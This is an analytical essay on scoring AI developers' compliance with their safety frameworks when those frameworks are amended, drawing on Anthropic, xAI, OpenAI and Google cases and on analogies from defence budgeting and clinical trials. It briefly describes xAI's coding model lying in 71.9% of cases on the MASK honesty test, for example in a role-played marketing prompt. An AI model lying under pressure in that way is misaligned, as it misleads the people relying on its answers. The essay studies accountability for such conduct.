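Real developers score below 100% when they fail to foresee their own conduct or don't bother to amend the text. For example, Anthropic's late tests in 2024 would have counted as on time if the company had extended its testing interval a week earlier. Scoring against the text in force can therefore penalise a company more for a small accident than for a large, planned weakening of its commitments.

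Scoring against the text in force does catch some conduct. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied in half or more of its answers on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher recounts that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty score of 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Whether or not that is right, a scorer could see the problem from the text then in force, without comparing it to earlier versions.

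Zhu records that by June 2026 xAI had replaced the number with a general promise to apply acceptance criteria to each risk. A scorer using the June text would have no fixed figure to compare with 71.9%.

### Whether publicity and approval steps prevent this

Defenders of scoring against the text in force can reply that amendments are public, so a developer that weakened every commitment just before acting would soon lose the trust its framework was supposed to earn.

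Publicity has some effect. Outsiders criticised Anthropic's changes of May 2025 and February 2026, and the company published explanations for both. But the criticism came after the changes had taken effect, and Anthropic reversed neither. Critics also have to notice a change before they can object to it, and Zhu found that developers' own accounts fail to identify most material changes.

Commercial pressure can outweigh the damage to a company's reputation. In a July 2024 article that Gallagher cites, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard safety policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns, even at a company that cared about safety. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, later told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while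 its competitors were "blazing ahead". Kaplan was explaining an open change of policy, not a stealth amendment, but his explanation suggests that concern for its reputation did not keep the company to its old commitment.

Using reputation to defend a score is also a problem because the public can only hold an amendment against a developer if somebody reports it. A tally that shows "100%" without listing amendments makes that less likely.

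Another reply is that approval steps slow a developer down. A board or safety officer may refuse a change, and even a short delay could stop a team from rewriting a rule the night before a release. But these steps are mostly internal. Anthropic's board can approve a change without the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent, and Microsoft's framework calls for review by one executive. Magic goes further and asks for input from outside security and safety advisers. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks a score of zero for involving internal auditors, who might otherwise question a convenient change.

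Anthropic amended its policy four times in the spring and summer of 2026, so approval can also be quick. Some of those amendments strengthened the policy, so their pace is not evidence about motive.

A minimum waiting period would do more to block the proof. If amendments took effect only 90 days after publication, a developer would have to predict its conduct three months ahead, and critics would have time to question them. None of the six clauses in the table, as METR quotes them, includes a waiting period.

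### Which document is in force

A developer may have more than one framework in force at once. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policies, describes the compliance framework as a much thinner document designed to satisfy the new law. Gallagher says it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments remain in the voluntary policy. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance framework would probably find that it had complied.

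There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents, since a company that risked a fine for missing any of its voluntary goals might set fewer of them. Anthropic's compliance framework is also stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because it promises a changelog as well as a justification for each material update. But the choice of document can affect a score as much as the choice of version. If Anthropic fell short of a commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy, it would lose a point in a tally based on that policy but not in one based on the compliance framework.

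The compliance framework has a version history of its own. Its changelog, which Zhu reproduces, lists four versions:

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | First version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Risk levels revised in all four categories |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Thresholds revised for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Automated research threshold revised again to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy |

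Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy had taken effect on 8 July. For the next sixteen days, Anthropic's two documents worded the threshold for automated AI research differently. METR judged that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, which falls within that period. To determine what crossing it required of Anthropic that day, a scorer would first have to choose which document to apply.

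Zhu could not obtain the first three versions of the compliance framework because they were no longer available on the portal that hosts it. The changelog gives the subject of each change but not the old wording. An outsider therefore cannot score what Anthropic did in, say, April 2026 against the text that applied at the time, unless somebody kept a copy.

OpenAI has a second document too. Zhu lists a Frontier Governance Framework, dated 28 May 2026, as a companion to its Preparedness Framework. A tally that covers both companies needs to name the document it uses for each.

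### When both sides accept the text but not its meaning

A scorer who has chosen a document and a version still has to decide what the words require. Gallagher describes two disputes from February 2026 about frameworks that had not changed for months.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework this classification required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model would act against its developer's intentions. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The company answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Two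 outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

The two readings lead to different scores. Suppose nine other commitments came due and OpenAI kept them all. If the critics are right, the tenth also came due and OpenAI broke it, so the score is 9 out of 10, or 90%. If OpenAI is right, the tenth depends on an ability that nobody can yet measure reliably, so a scorer would have to leave it out and report 9 out of 9, or 100%. Amending one commitment in ten could change the score by the same amount, but in this case the text stayed the same.

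OpenAI's admission that the text could be misread counts slightly in its favour, since a company that wanted to hide a breach would be unlikely to draw attention to it. But OpenAI wrote the clause and benefits from the lenient reading. Gallagher points out that no independent body could decide between the readings before the release.

The other dispute concerns Google, which updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, on 12 February. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind promised in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework to do a further risk assessment when a later version of a model showed "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

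The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. In reply to a follow-up question, the spokesperson said that Google had run additional evaluations and that they showed the update was safe. Seven days after the update, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

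The jump in the test score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares a special reasoning mode with the ordinary model, and some of the gain may come from the mode. Still, an increase of more than 50 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing material had changed.

Even so, Google may have kept its commitment. In the framework passage that METR quotes, Google promises an assessment but not its publication, so the additional evaluations could be enough if they covered the risks in the framework. If Gallagher's inference is correct, a different sentence applies, in which Google DeepMind promises a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. To score either commitment, an outsider would need to know which model people were using on 12 February and what Google had tested by then.

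## Scoring against the original text

A scorer can instead hold a developer to an earlier version of its framework. If Anthropic's security in May 2025 met the standard only as amended by the new insider footnote, the company would pass under the text in force but fail under the original. Scoring against the original also stops a developer from guaranteeing itself a score of 100% by amending every commitment before it acts.

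The argument for the rule starts from the purpose of a commitment, which is to bind a developer when keeping it is burdensome. Other people rely on it in the meantime. Only the person who received a promise can cancel it, so a developer that rewrites its own commitment still owes what it first promised. A scorer should therefore check whether the developer delivered it.

### Why a commitment should hold when it becomes costly

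A developer doesn't need a commitment to do what it would have done anyway. For example, a promise to give outside testers four weeks matters most when a competitor is about to release a model and waiting would cost the developer sales.

According to *Promises* (2008), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the subject, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a promise gives people a reason to do what they promised and a further reason to set aside most considerations against it. A developer that amends a commitment because it has become expensive is acting on a consideration that the commitment should have excluded.

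Raz's "most" allows exceptions. For example, if new research shows that a promised test measures nothing useful, running it would protect nobody. Raz's premise therefore supports scoring against the original text more strongly when a developer's costs have changed than when the developer has learned something new.

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training if necessary.

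### Who relied on the frameworks

Governments are the best-documented audience. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's own policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, says that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This shows that legislators built on the general practice, but not that they relied on any particular clause.

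In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic hoped that the policy would be a prototype for other companies and might inform regulators. Other companies did publish similar frameworks, but these cannot show whether any company held back a model because it trusted Anthropic to do the same.

Some individuals also understood the policy as a firm promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's post about the 2026 rewrite, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. The commenter gave a public example of one such conversation, and another critic of the rewrite described them as routine. Karnofsky had conceded in the post that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Employees may have joined the company, and investors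 may have funded it, partly because they understood the policy this way, though their motives are harder to document.

A company can also benefit when others rely on its promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked how far Anthropic had broken promises or gained from people's reactions to them. A company that wins goodwill with a strict text and later weakens that text keeps some of the goodwill, which is a reason to keep publishing how its conduct compares with the original.

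### Who can release a developer from its promise

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind, but several of their theories give the person who receives a promise, the promisee, control over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three that bear on safety frameworks:

- **Assurance.** T. M. Scanlon's Principle F applies when A deliberately leads B to expect something, knowing that B wants to be assured of it, and both understand this. Without a special justification, A must then do it unless B consents to A's not doing it.
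- **Authority.** David Owens argued that a promise gives the promisee authority over what the promiser does. If you promise me a lift home, I can require you to drive me or let you off.
- **Reliance.** For Judith Jarvis Thomson, a promise invites someone to plan around it, and breaking it wrongs them if they lose something as a result.

On the first two accounts, the promiser cannot simply withdraw. If it could, the promise would not bind it. Thomas Hobbes argued that whoever can bind can also release, so someone who "is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound".

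Anthropic's amendment procedure is close to Hobbes's case because the company's own board approves each change. The Long-Term Benefit Trust might represent outsiders, but the board only has to consult it.

It is less clear who the promisee of a published policy is. It could be the public, but theories of promising usually require the promisee to accept or at least know about the promise, and most people have never heard of the policy. The philosopher Hallie Liberto argues that acceptance can come later, even from someone nobody had identified when the promise began to bind. Readers who came to rely on the policy might therefore qualify as promisees. But they have no representative who could consent to an amendment on their behalf, so if they are the promisees, release from the promise is almost impossible.

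A framework may be more like an oath than an ordinary promise. Kyle Fruh argues that oaths bind people without being owed to anyone in particular, and Alida Liberman argues that some vows cannot be revoked. A developer that had made such a vow would have less freedom to amend its policy than one that had only made a promise.

On another view, the identity of the promisee matters less. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts theories on which breaking a promise directly wrongs the disappointed person with theories on which it violates a duty to follow the rules of a shared practice. On the second kind of theory, a developer that abandons its commitments whenever they are inconvenient damages the practice of publishing frameworks, because readers will also trust other developers' frameworks less.

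### Whether the right to amend defeats the argument

All of this assumes that the developer made an unconditional promise, but frameworks contain amendment clauses. On Owens's account, promisees have only the authority the promise gives them, so a developer that amends its policy by the stated procedure does not need anyone's consent.

How much the clause excuses depends on what it covered. Version 1.0 allowed for "course corrections", but Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental. It said it might loosen the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and explain its case publicly as far as possible. In a footnote, Anthropic also rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models would make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

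Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The emergency clause in version 1.0 was much narrower than that. Someone who read version 1.0 in 2023 had fair warning that Anthropic might correct the policy, but less warning that it might retreat from its commitments because of ordinary competition.

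On Scanlon's account, what a company leads people to expect outside the document also matters. If employees repeatedly described the policy as binding, the amendment clause would not fully cancel the expectation they created. But Scanlon also discusses an awkward case for his theory, a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. Similarly, a developer that constantly amended its framework might create no expectations and so owe nothing. A scorer should not lower the standard for a developer because people have stopped trusting it.

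The right to amend a commitment is a good defence against accusations of breaking it, at least when the amendment is within the scope of the clause. The original text is still relevant to a score. An airline may reserve the right to change its timetable, but passengers can still reasonably ask how often its flights leave at the time shown when they bought their tickets.

### Four meanings of "original"

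A scorer who accepts this argument still has to choose which version of the commitment to score against. The table shows how Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 scores under four possible readings.

| Reading of "original" | Version it selects | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| First version ever | 1.0 | Leaves out commitments added later |
| Version that others relied on | 1.0 for a government that read it in 2023; a later one for other people | Different people relied on different texts |
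| Version just before the amendment | 2.1 for the insider footnote | Hides changes made in several steps |
| Strongest version ever published | Clauses taken from several versions | Creates a policy that never existed |

The first version of a framework is usually the easiest to identify, and the developer cannot change which version came first. But Anthropic added its threshold for automated AI research only in version 2.0, so a tally based on version 1.0 would ignore the safeguards it later attached to that threshold. Scoring against the first version also favors developers that started with a short, vague framework, because those that started with a detailed one would lose marks for every wrong guess.

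The version that others relied on fits the argument best, but people rarely record which version they relied on. Version 2.2 was in force when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, but a legislator might have formed a view of Anthropic from version 1.0 two years earlier. A scorer would also need to decide whose reliance counts.

Using the version just before the amendment avoids this problem and gives the developer credit for earlier, well-founded corrections, but it can understate weakening that happens over several amendments. Suppose a developer promises outside testers four weeks, cuts this to three in January and to two in April, and then gives them three. A comparison with the January version shows no shortfall, although the testers had a week less than the developer first promised. Zhu traced changes between consecutive versions, which is the right design for measuring disclosure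 of each revision, but a tally of conduct based on the same pairs would miss this gradual weakening.

Scoring against the strongest version ever published would catch drift, but it would also combine demands that no developer accepted at the same time. For example, a scorer would require both the fixed tests of version 1.0 and the positive case for safety that replaced them in version 2.0. A developer that tried a strict rule for six months and found it unworkable would always be scored against it, which would give developers a good reason not to try strict rules.

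A workable compromise is to score against the version in force on a stated date when people had reason to rely on it, such as the day of an international summit or the day a law passed. The scorer should fix the date before examining the amendments. Otherwise they could easily pick the version that gives the result they prefer.

### The promise to define ASL-4

One of Anthropic's earliest promises shows how much depends on this choice. In 2023 the company defined safety levels ASL-2 and ASL-3, but thought it was too early to specify levels for models far beyond those it had. It promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", and so on up the scale. This meant the company would decide how to recognise the next level of danger before it had a model that might have reached that level.

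On the day Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company's current policy did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

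Both sides were partly right. Version 2.2 contained a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and Anthropic expected such models to need ASL-4. But it left the content of the ASL-4 safeguards for that threshold to "a future update". Lovely replied to the company that the 2023 promise had covered not only thresholds but also "warning sign evaluations", which are tests that show when a model is approaching the next level. The current policy did not set out these tests in detail.

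The wording of version 1.0 supports more than one standard. A footnote describes an ASL as primarily a set of safety measures, which suggests that defining ASL-4 meant specifying its safeguards. The more detailed clauses mention only ASL-4's capabilities and warning-sign evaluations. They also set an earlier deadline than the one in Lovely's report, requiring both before Anthropic continued training a model that had triggered its ASL-3 tests, not just before release.

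| Text | What it required | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, general promise | Define ASL-4 by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3 | Fell short, if "define" included the safeguards |
| Version 1.0, detailed clauses | Define ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations before training an ASL-3 model | Capabilities defined, but possibly late; no detailed evaluations in the policy |
| Versions 2.1 and 2.2 | Reconsider all thresholds when upgrading safeguards; describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reaches it | No shortfall shown |

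The middle row could be scored in several ways. Anthropic may have met the detailed clauses if it had suitable evaluations but did not publish them. It announced it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, which implies it assessed the model somehow. A scorer who treats the capabilities and the evaluations as two commitments might record one as kept and the other as unclear. A defender of Anthropic could argue that the promise never came due, because the company adopted ASL-3 as a precaution without concluding that Opus 4 required it. That defence is weaker under version 1.0, in which the tests were deliberately cautious and the deadline depended on triggering them.

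The date of the change is uncertain too. The spokesperson pointed to version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but that version's changelog does not mention the promise. The changelog for version 2.1, published on 31 March 2025, records a decision "not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels. A scorer using the version just before the change would choose version 1.0 if the spokesperson is right and version 2.0 if the changelog is right.

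"Quietly" in Lovely's title is therefore only partly fair. Anthropic disclosed the change, gave a sensible reason and named a replacement seven weeks before the release. However, as Lovely noted in an update, the main version history on Anthropic's website did not highlight the change, and readers had to open a linked document to find it. Even so, someone who had counted on Anthropic to settle the ASL-4 safeguards before training more dangerous models did not get what version 1.0 had led them to expect.

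### Texts that a developer cannot amend alone

Some commitments have a text that no single company controls. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments include testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. The companies made these commitments to the US government, which could in principle release them. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody undid the commitments.

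In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies against this text. They divided it into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and gave each company one point or none per indicator. Two scorers worked independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, averaging 17% according to the abstract and 23% according to the results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text but 100% in the results table.

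These figures measure only the adherence that companies disclosed. Wang and colleagues counted what a company itself had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, journalism and outside analysis, and gave no point without sufficient evidence. But only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. Anthropic received no point for restricting access to weights to staff who needed it, although version 1.0 of its policy had promised to do so. Its report on ASL-3 security, which described such controls, appeared after the cut-off.

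A shared text lets a scorer compare companies by the same standard, and a company cannot raise its score by changing the wording it is scored against. But a text broad enough for sixteen companies may fit some of them badly. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies without models that generate audio or images received the points automatically. If a company had 13 of 30 points (43%) and four of them were automatic, excluding those four from both the points earned and the points available would lower its score to 9 of 26 (35%).

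Vague wording in the original text is a larger problem. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The insider footnote raises the same problem. The White House text requires a "robust insider threat detection program". Anthropic could not change that wording in May 2025, but it did not need to, because a company can run such a programme and still exclude many employees from the threats its security must withstand.

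Even this text changed. The July version covered models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. In September the White House replaced this with models more powerful than the company's own best. For a company behind the frontier, the new wording covered more models. No company made this change to meet its own target, but a scorer still has to say which wording applies.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, combine a shared text with individual texts from the signatories. Wang and colleagues describe eight commitments meant to improve risk management, increase accountability and give outsiders enough transparency. No signatory can amend the shared text alone, and scoring against it can reveal failures that a tally of frameworks would miss. For example, a scorer can record that Mistral AI and Zhipu AI signed but have not published the frameworks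 they promised.

The Seoul text offers less protection against weakening for companies that have published frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, and Anthropic, for example, stated in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helped satisfy both the Seoul and White House commitments. A company that loosens a detailed rule in its framework may still satisfy a general promise to manage risk.

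### Obsolete rules and real improvements

Critics of scoring against the original text can point out that it would keep bad rules in force. Anthropic compared writing version 1.0 to "building the airplane while flying it", and expected its early ideas about ASL-4 to differ greatly from the final version.

A score only records that the developer departed from the old rule, though. It doesn't oblige anyone to follow that rule, and the scorer can publish the developer's reasons beside the result. This works when only a few rules are outdated, but after several years most of the shortfalls might concern rules that nobody would defend. The percentage would then be a poor measure of whether the developer could be trusted, which is a good reason to move the fixed date to a more recent one from time to time and keep the old results on record.

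Scoring against the original text can also count an improvement as a broken commitment, such as when a developer replaces a weak test with a harder one. The scorer can avoid this by checking whether the developer did at least as much as the original text required.

Exchanges of one kind of safeguard for another are harder to score. Anthropic argues in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may become less safe. It therefore gave up some unilateral commitments and took on new duties, including regular risk reports. Suppose a developer drops three of its twelve commitments and stops doing what they required, then adds six new ones and keeps all fifteen it now has. It scores 9 of 12 (75%) against the original text and 15 of 15 (100%) against the text in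 force.

The lower score gives no credit for the six additions. A scorer can list the new commitments separately, but to count them as offsetting the old ones, the scorer would have to decide how much risk reports matter compared with, say, a promise not to release certain models. That would be a judgement about safety policy, which should not be hidden in an adherence score.

### Whether tallies discourage ambitious promises

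Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, has argued that a tally used as a "wall of shame" for broken commitments discourages companies from making commitments specific enough to break. He thinks a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that makes none.

A bare percentage can easily rank a developer that promises little above one that promises and delivers more. A developer that keeps sixteen of twenty demanding commitments scores 80%, while one that keeps all four of its easy commitments scores 100%. Scoring against the original text adds to the pressure to promise less, because a developer that promises too much cannot repair its score by amending the promise later. Lawyers would therefore have good reason to recommend "we aim to" over "we will".

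Anthropic moved in this direction in 2026. The goals in its new safety roadmaps are "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress towards them. But Anthropic said it made the change because of how competitors were behaving, so we can't conclude that fear of tallies caused it.

Publishing the counts as well as the percentage would help readers distinguish sixteen kept promises from four. A table showing which companies never promised a practice, which promised it and which follow it would also help. Stein-Perlman thought such a table would be a limited improvement, because nearly all existing commitments are too weak or vague. He considered tracking compliance overrated compared with tracking whether a company is on course to be safe.

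Scoring companies against a shared text removes part of their incentive to promise little. Apple was scored on the same 30 indicators as OpenAI, so it could not have raised its White House score by writing easier commitments. It could have declined to sign, but then it would have had no score.

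## Scoring against both texts

A scorer can judge the same conduct against an original text and the text in force, and publish both results. Each commitment that came due under both texts then falls into one of four cells:

| | Conduct met the text in force | Conduct fell short of the text in force |
|---|---|---|
| **Conduct met the original text** | Kept under both | Kept under the original only |
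| **Conduct fell short of the original text** | Kept under the text in force only | Broken under both |

If the developer kept a commitment under both texts, any amendment made no difference to the result.

Pre-emptive weakenings appear among the commitments that were kept under the text in force but not under the earlier text. Other amendments can produce the same result, so the scorer still has to apply the direction and timing tests. Anthropic's insider amendment may belong in this category, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the old footnote.

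When a developer keeps a commitment under the original text but not under the text in force, it has usually raised its own standard and then missed it. Suppose it first promised outside testers two weeks with a model, raised this to four and gave them three. It broke the promise in force, but the testers still got more time than it first promised. Scoring only against the text in force would give this developer the same result as one that had promised four weeks from the start and given three.

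If conduct fell short of both texts, the choice of text cannot excuse it.

The two percentages follow from the four counts. Let *a* be the number of commitments kept under both texts, *b* the number kept under the text in force only, *c* the number kept under the original only and *d* the number broken under both. With *N* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*:

- score against the text in force = (*a* + *b*) ÷ *N*
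- score against the original text = (*a* + *c*) ÷ *N*
- gap between the scores = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *N*

Because the gap depends on *b* minus *c*, loosened and tightened commitments can cancel out. A developer with counts of 14, 2, 2 and 2 scores 16 of 20 (80%) against either text. So does a developer with counts of 16, 0, 0 and 4, although amendments affected none of its results. Readers can distinguish the two developers only if the scorer publishes all four counts.

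### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's release of a coding model in August 2025 is a case of a commitment broken under both texts. The commitment concerned MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, gives an example. The model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the question without the role, and if the answers differ, the marketing assistant's answer counts as a lie.

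In a draft framework dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) proposed a limit of "<X% lying on MASK (e.g. <50%)". On 20 August, xAI (2025) published the finished framework, which set a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" as its criterion for deploying a model. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9%. The company announced the model on 28 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI releases agentic coding model aimed at high speed* (2025).

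xAI's defence was that it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". It suggested that its safety training might have contributed to the high rate, because it taught the model to answer every query that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. But xAI also acknowledged in the model card that customers could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the same tests as on Grok 4.

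The AI Lab Watch post answers that the criterion had no exception for a model's purpose or capabilities, which is true of the sentence that sets the limit. However, in the framework's last section, xAI called it "conceivable" that the benefits of a particular type of release could outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. This is the best textual argument for the company, but xAI did not make it in the model card. The example xAI gave was also much narrower, involving the release of a model with dangerous hacking abilities to trusted parties who would use it for defence. A scorer can reasonably record the commitment as broken and mention the clause in a note.

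The result under the February draft is less certain. The 50% figure was only an example, and the draft applied to future models "not currently in development". Outsiders do not know whether work on Grok Code Fast 1 had begun by then. If the scorer treats the August framework as the original text because it was the first finished version, the original and the text in force are the same document, and the model fell short of it.

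xAI (2025) left the limit unchanged when it revised the framework on 30 December, four months after exceeding it. Then, in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced the figure with a general criterion: the company decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. Zhu coded this as a weakening. The same revision materially changed 34 existing commitments, and 24 of those changes weakened, removed or relocated one. Zhu found no changelog or announcement explaining any of them.

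The June text could be stricter in practice if xAI judges risks severely, but it removes the figure outsiders used to check compliance. The change came ten months after Grok Code Fast 1 was released, so it cannot excuse that model and was not a pre-emptive weakening of its limit, though it could be one for later models. If xAI released a model with a rate of 60% today, it would break the old limit but might meet the new criterion.

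xAI's breach of this commitment is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was. The AI Lab Watch post argues that a tendency to lie when prompted has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and that a 50% limit would be far too high even if it did. The lying rate also leaves out evasive answers, for example, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases but was honest in only 14%. An adherence score can record that xAI broke the rule without implying that the rule was a good one.

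In the same framework, xAI set a second limit, promising that its models would answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal benchmark. The model card gives results for other tests of harmful requests, but not for that benchmark. Commitments like this one belong in none of the four cells, and a scorer should list them separately as unclear.

The case also shows that a public breach can go unnoticed for weeks. xAI had published the 71.9% figure itself, but about a month after the release, The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) described the violation as previously unreported. In that article, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of trying to break its policy quietly.

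### Two baselines for the cost of weapons

The US government has long dealt with a similar problem in military spending. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which dates from the early 1980s, the Defense Department must notify Congress when the unit cost of a major weapons programme rises too far above its baseline, the approved estimate. The law, now in chapter 325 of title 10 of the US Code, sets two levels of breach and measures each against two baselines:

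| Breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | At least 15% | At least 30% |
| Critical | At least 25% | At least 50% |

Until 2006 the law used only the current baseline. The department could revise that baseline when costs rose and measure later growth from the higher figure. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, warned that comparisons with the latest baseline gave an incomplete picture of how far costs had risen. Congress added the original baseline in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2006.

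Suppose an aircraft has an original baseline of $100 million, and its cost rises by 14% four times, with a new baseline after each rise. No rise reaches the 15% limit, so the programme never breaches its current baseline. But after the third rise the aircraft costs $148 million, 48% above the original baseline, which is a significant breach. After the fourth it costs $169 million, 69% above the original, which is a critical breach.

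A developer that cuts outside testers' time a little in each version of its framework does much the same thing, and a comparison with the original text shows the total cut.

Congress also allowed more growth over the original baseline than over the current one, since early estimates are often wrong. The department can revise the original baseline, but only after a critical breach, when it already has to justify the programme to Congress. A scorer of safety frameworks could likewise wait for a published review of the changes before treating a later version as the original text.

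The comparison has limits. Costs are all in dollars, but there is no common unit for how much a promise about insiders or testers has weakened, so a scorer can't simply allow 30% slippage. Reporting against the second baseline makes growth harder to hide, but it doesn't guarantee restraint either. After a critical breach, the law presumes that the department will end the programme unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security. In July 2024 the department certified the Sentinel nuclear missile programme, although its estimated cost had risen by 81% to about $141 billion.

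### Declared changes in clinical trials

Medical researchers handle changed promises differently. Before a clinical trial starts, they are supposed to specify its outcomes, the measurements that will show whether a treatment works. Otherwise, they could look at the data first and report whichever outcomes made the treatment look best.

COMPare, a project led from the University of Oxford, checked whether published trials had kept to their specified outcomes. The team examined every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a set of guidelines under which authors should report every specified outcome and explain any change.

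The team compared each report with the protocol written before the trial or, if none was available, with the trial's entry in a public registry. Whenever it found an undisclosed discrepancy, it sent the journal a letter for publication. Goldacre and colleagues reported these results:

- Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that called for a letter.
- On average, trials correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones.
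- They added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without declaring that these were new.
- Journals published 23 of the 58 letters (40%), after a median delay of 99 days.

Only 29 of the trials (43%) had a publicly available protocol from before the trial. Scorers of safety frameworks face the same difficulty when a developer withdraws an old version.

COMPare held trial reports to the original text, but accepted a change if the authors declared it in the report. It did not accept a change that appeared only in a later protocol or registry entry, because a reader of the report would not have known about it.

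Applied to safety frameworks, this rule would score Anthropic's insider amendment leniently, because the company published both wordings, and xAI's unexplained changes of June 2026 severely. It would also reward developers for better changelogs. But a developer could announce every weakening, act on it and still score 100%. Disclosure lets readers trust a study's result less when researchers have changed the outcome, but it doesn't give testers back the two weeks they lose when a developer cuts their time from four weeks to two. A tally should therefore record disclosure next to the result instead of changing the result because of it.

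The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that COMPare compared documents too rigidly. They pointed out that registry entries and early protocols can be vague or incomplete, and that editors need judgement to decide whether a difference matters. They also cautioned readers against treating the project's assessments as an accurate measure of a trial's quality. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none of the letters.

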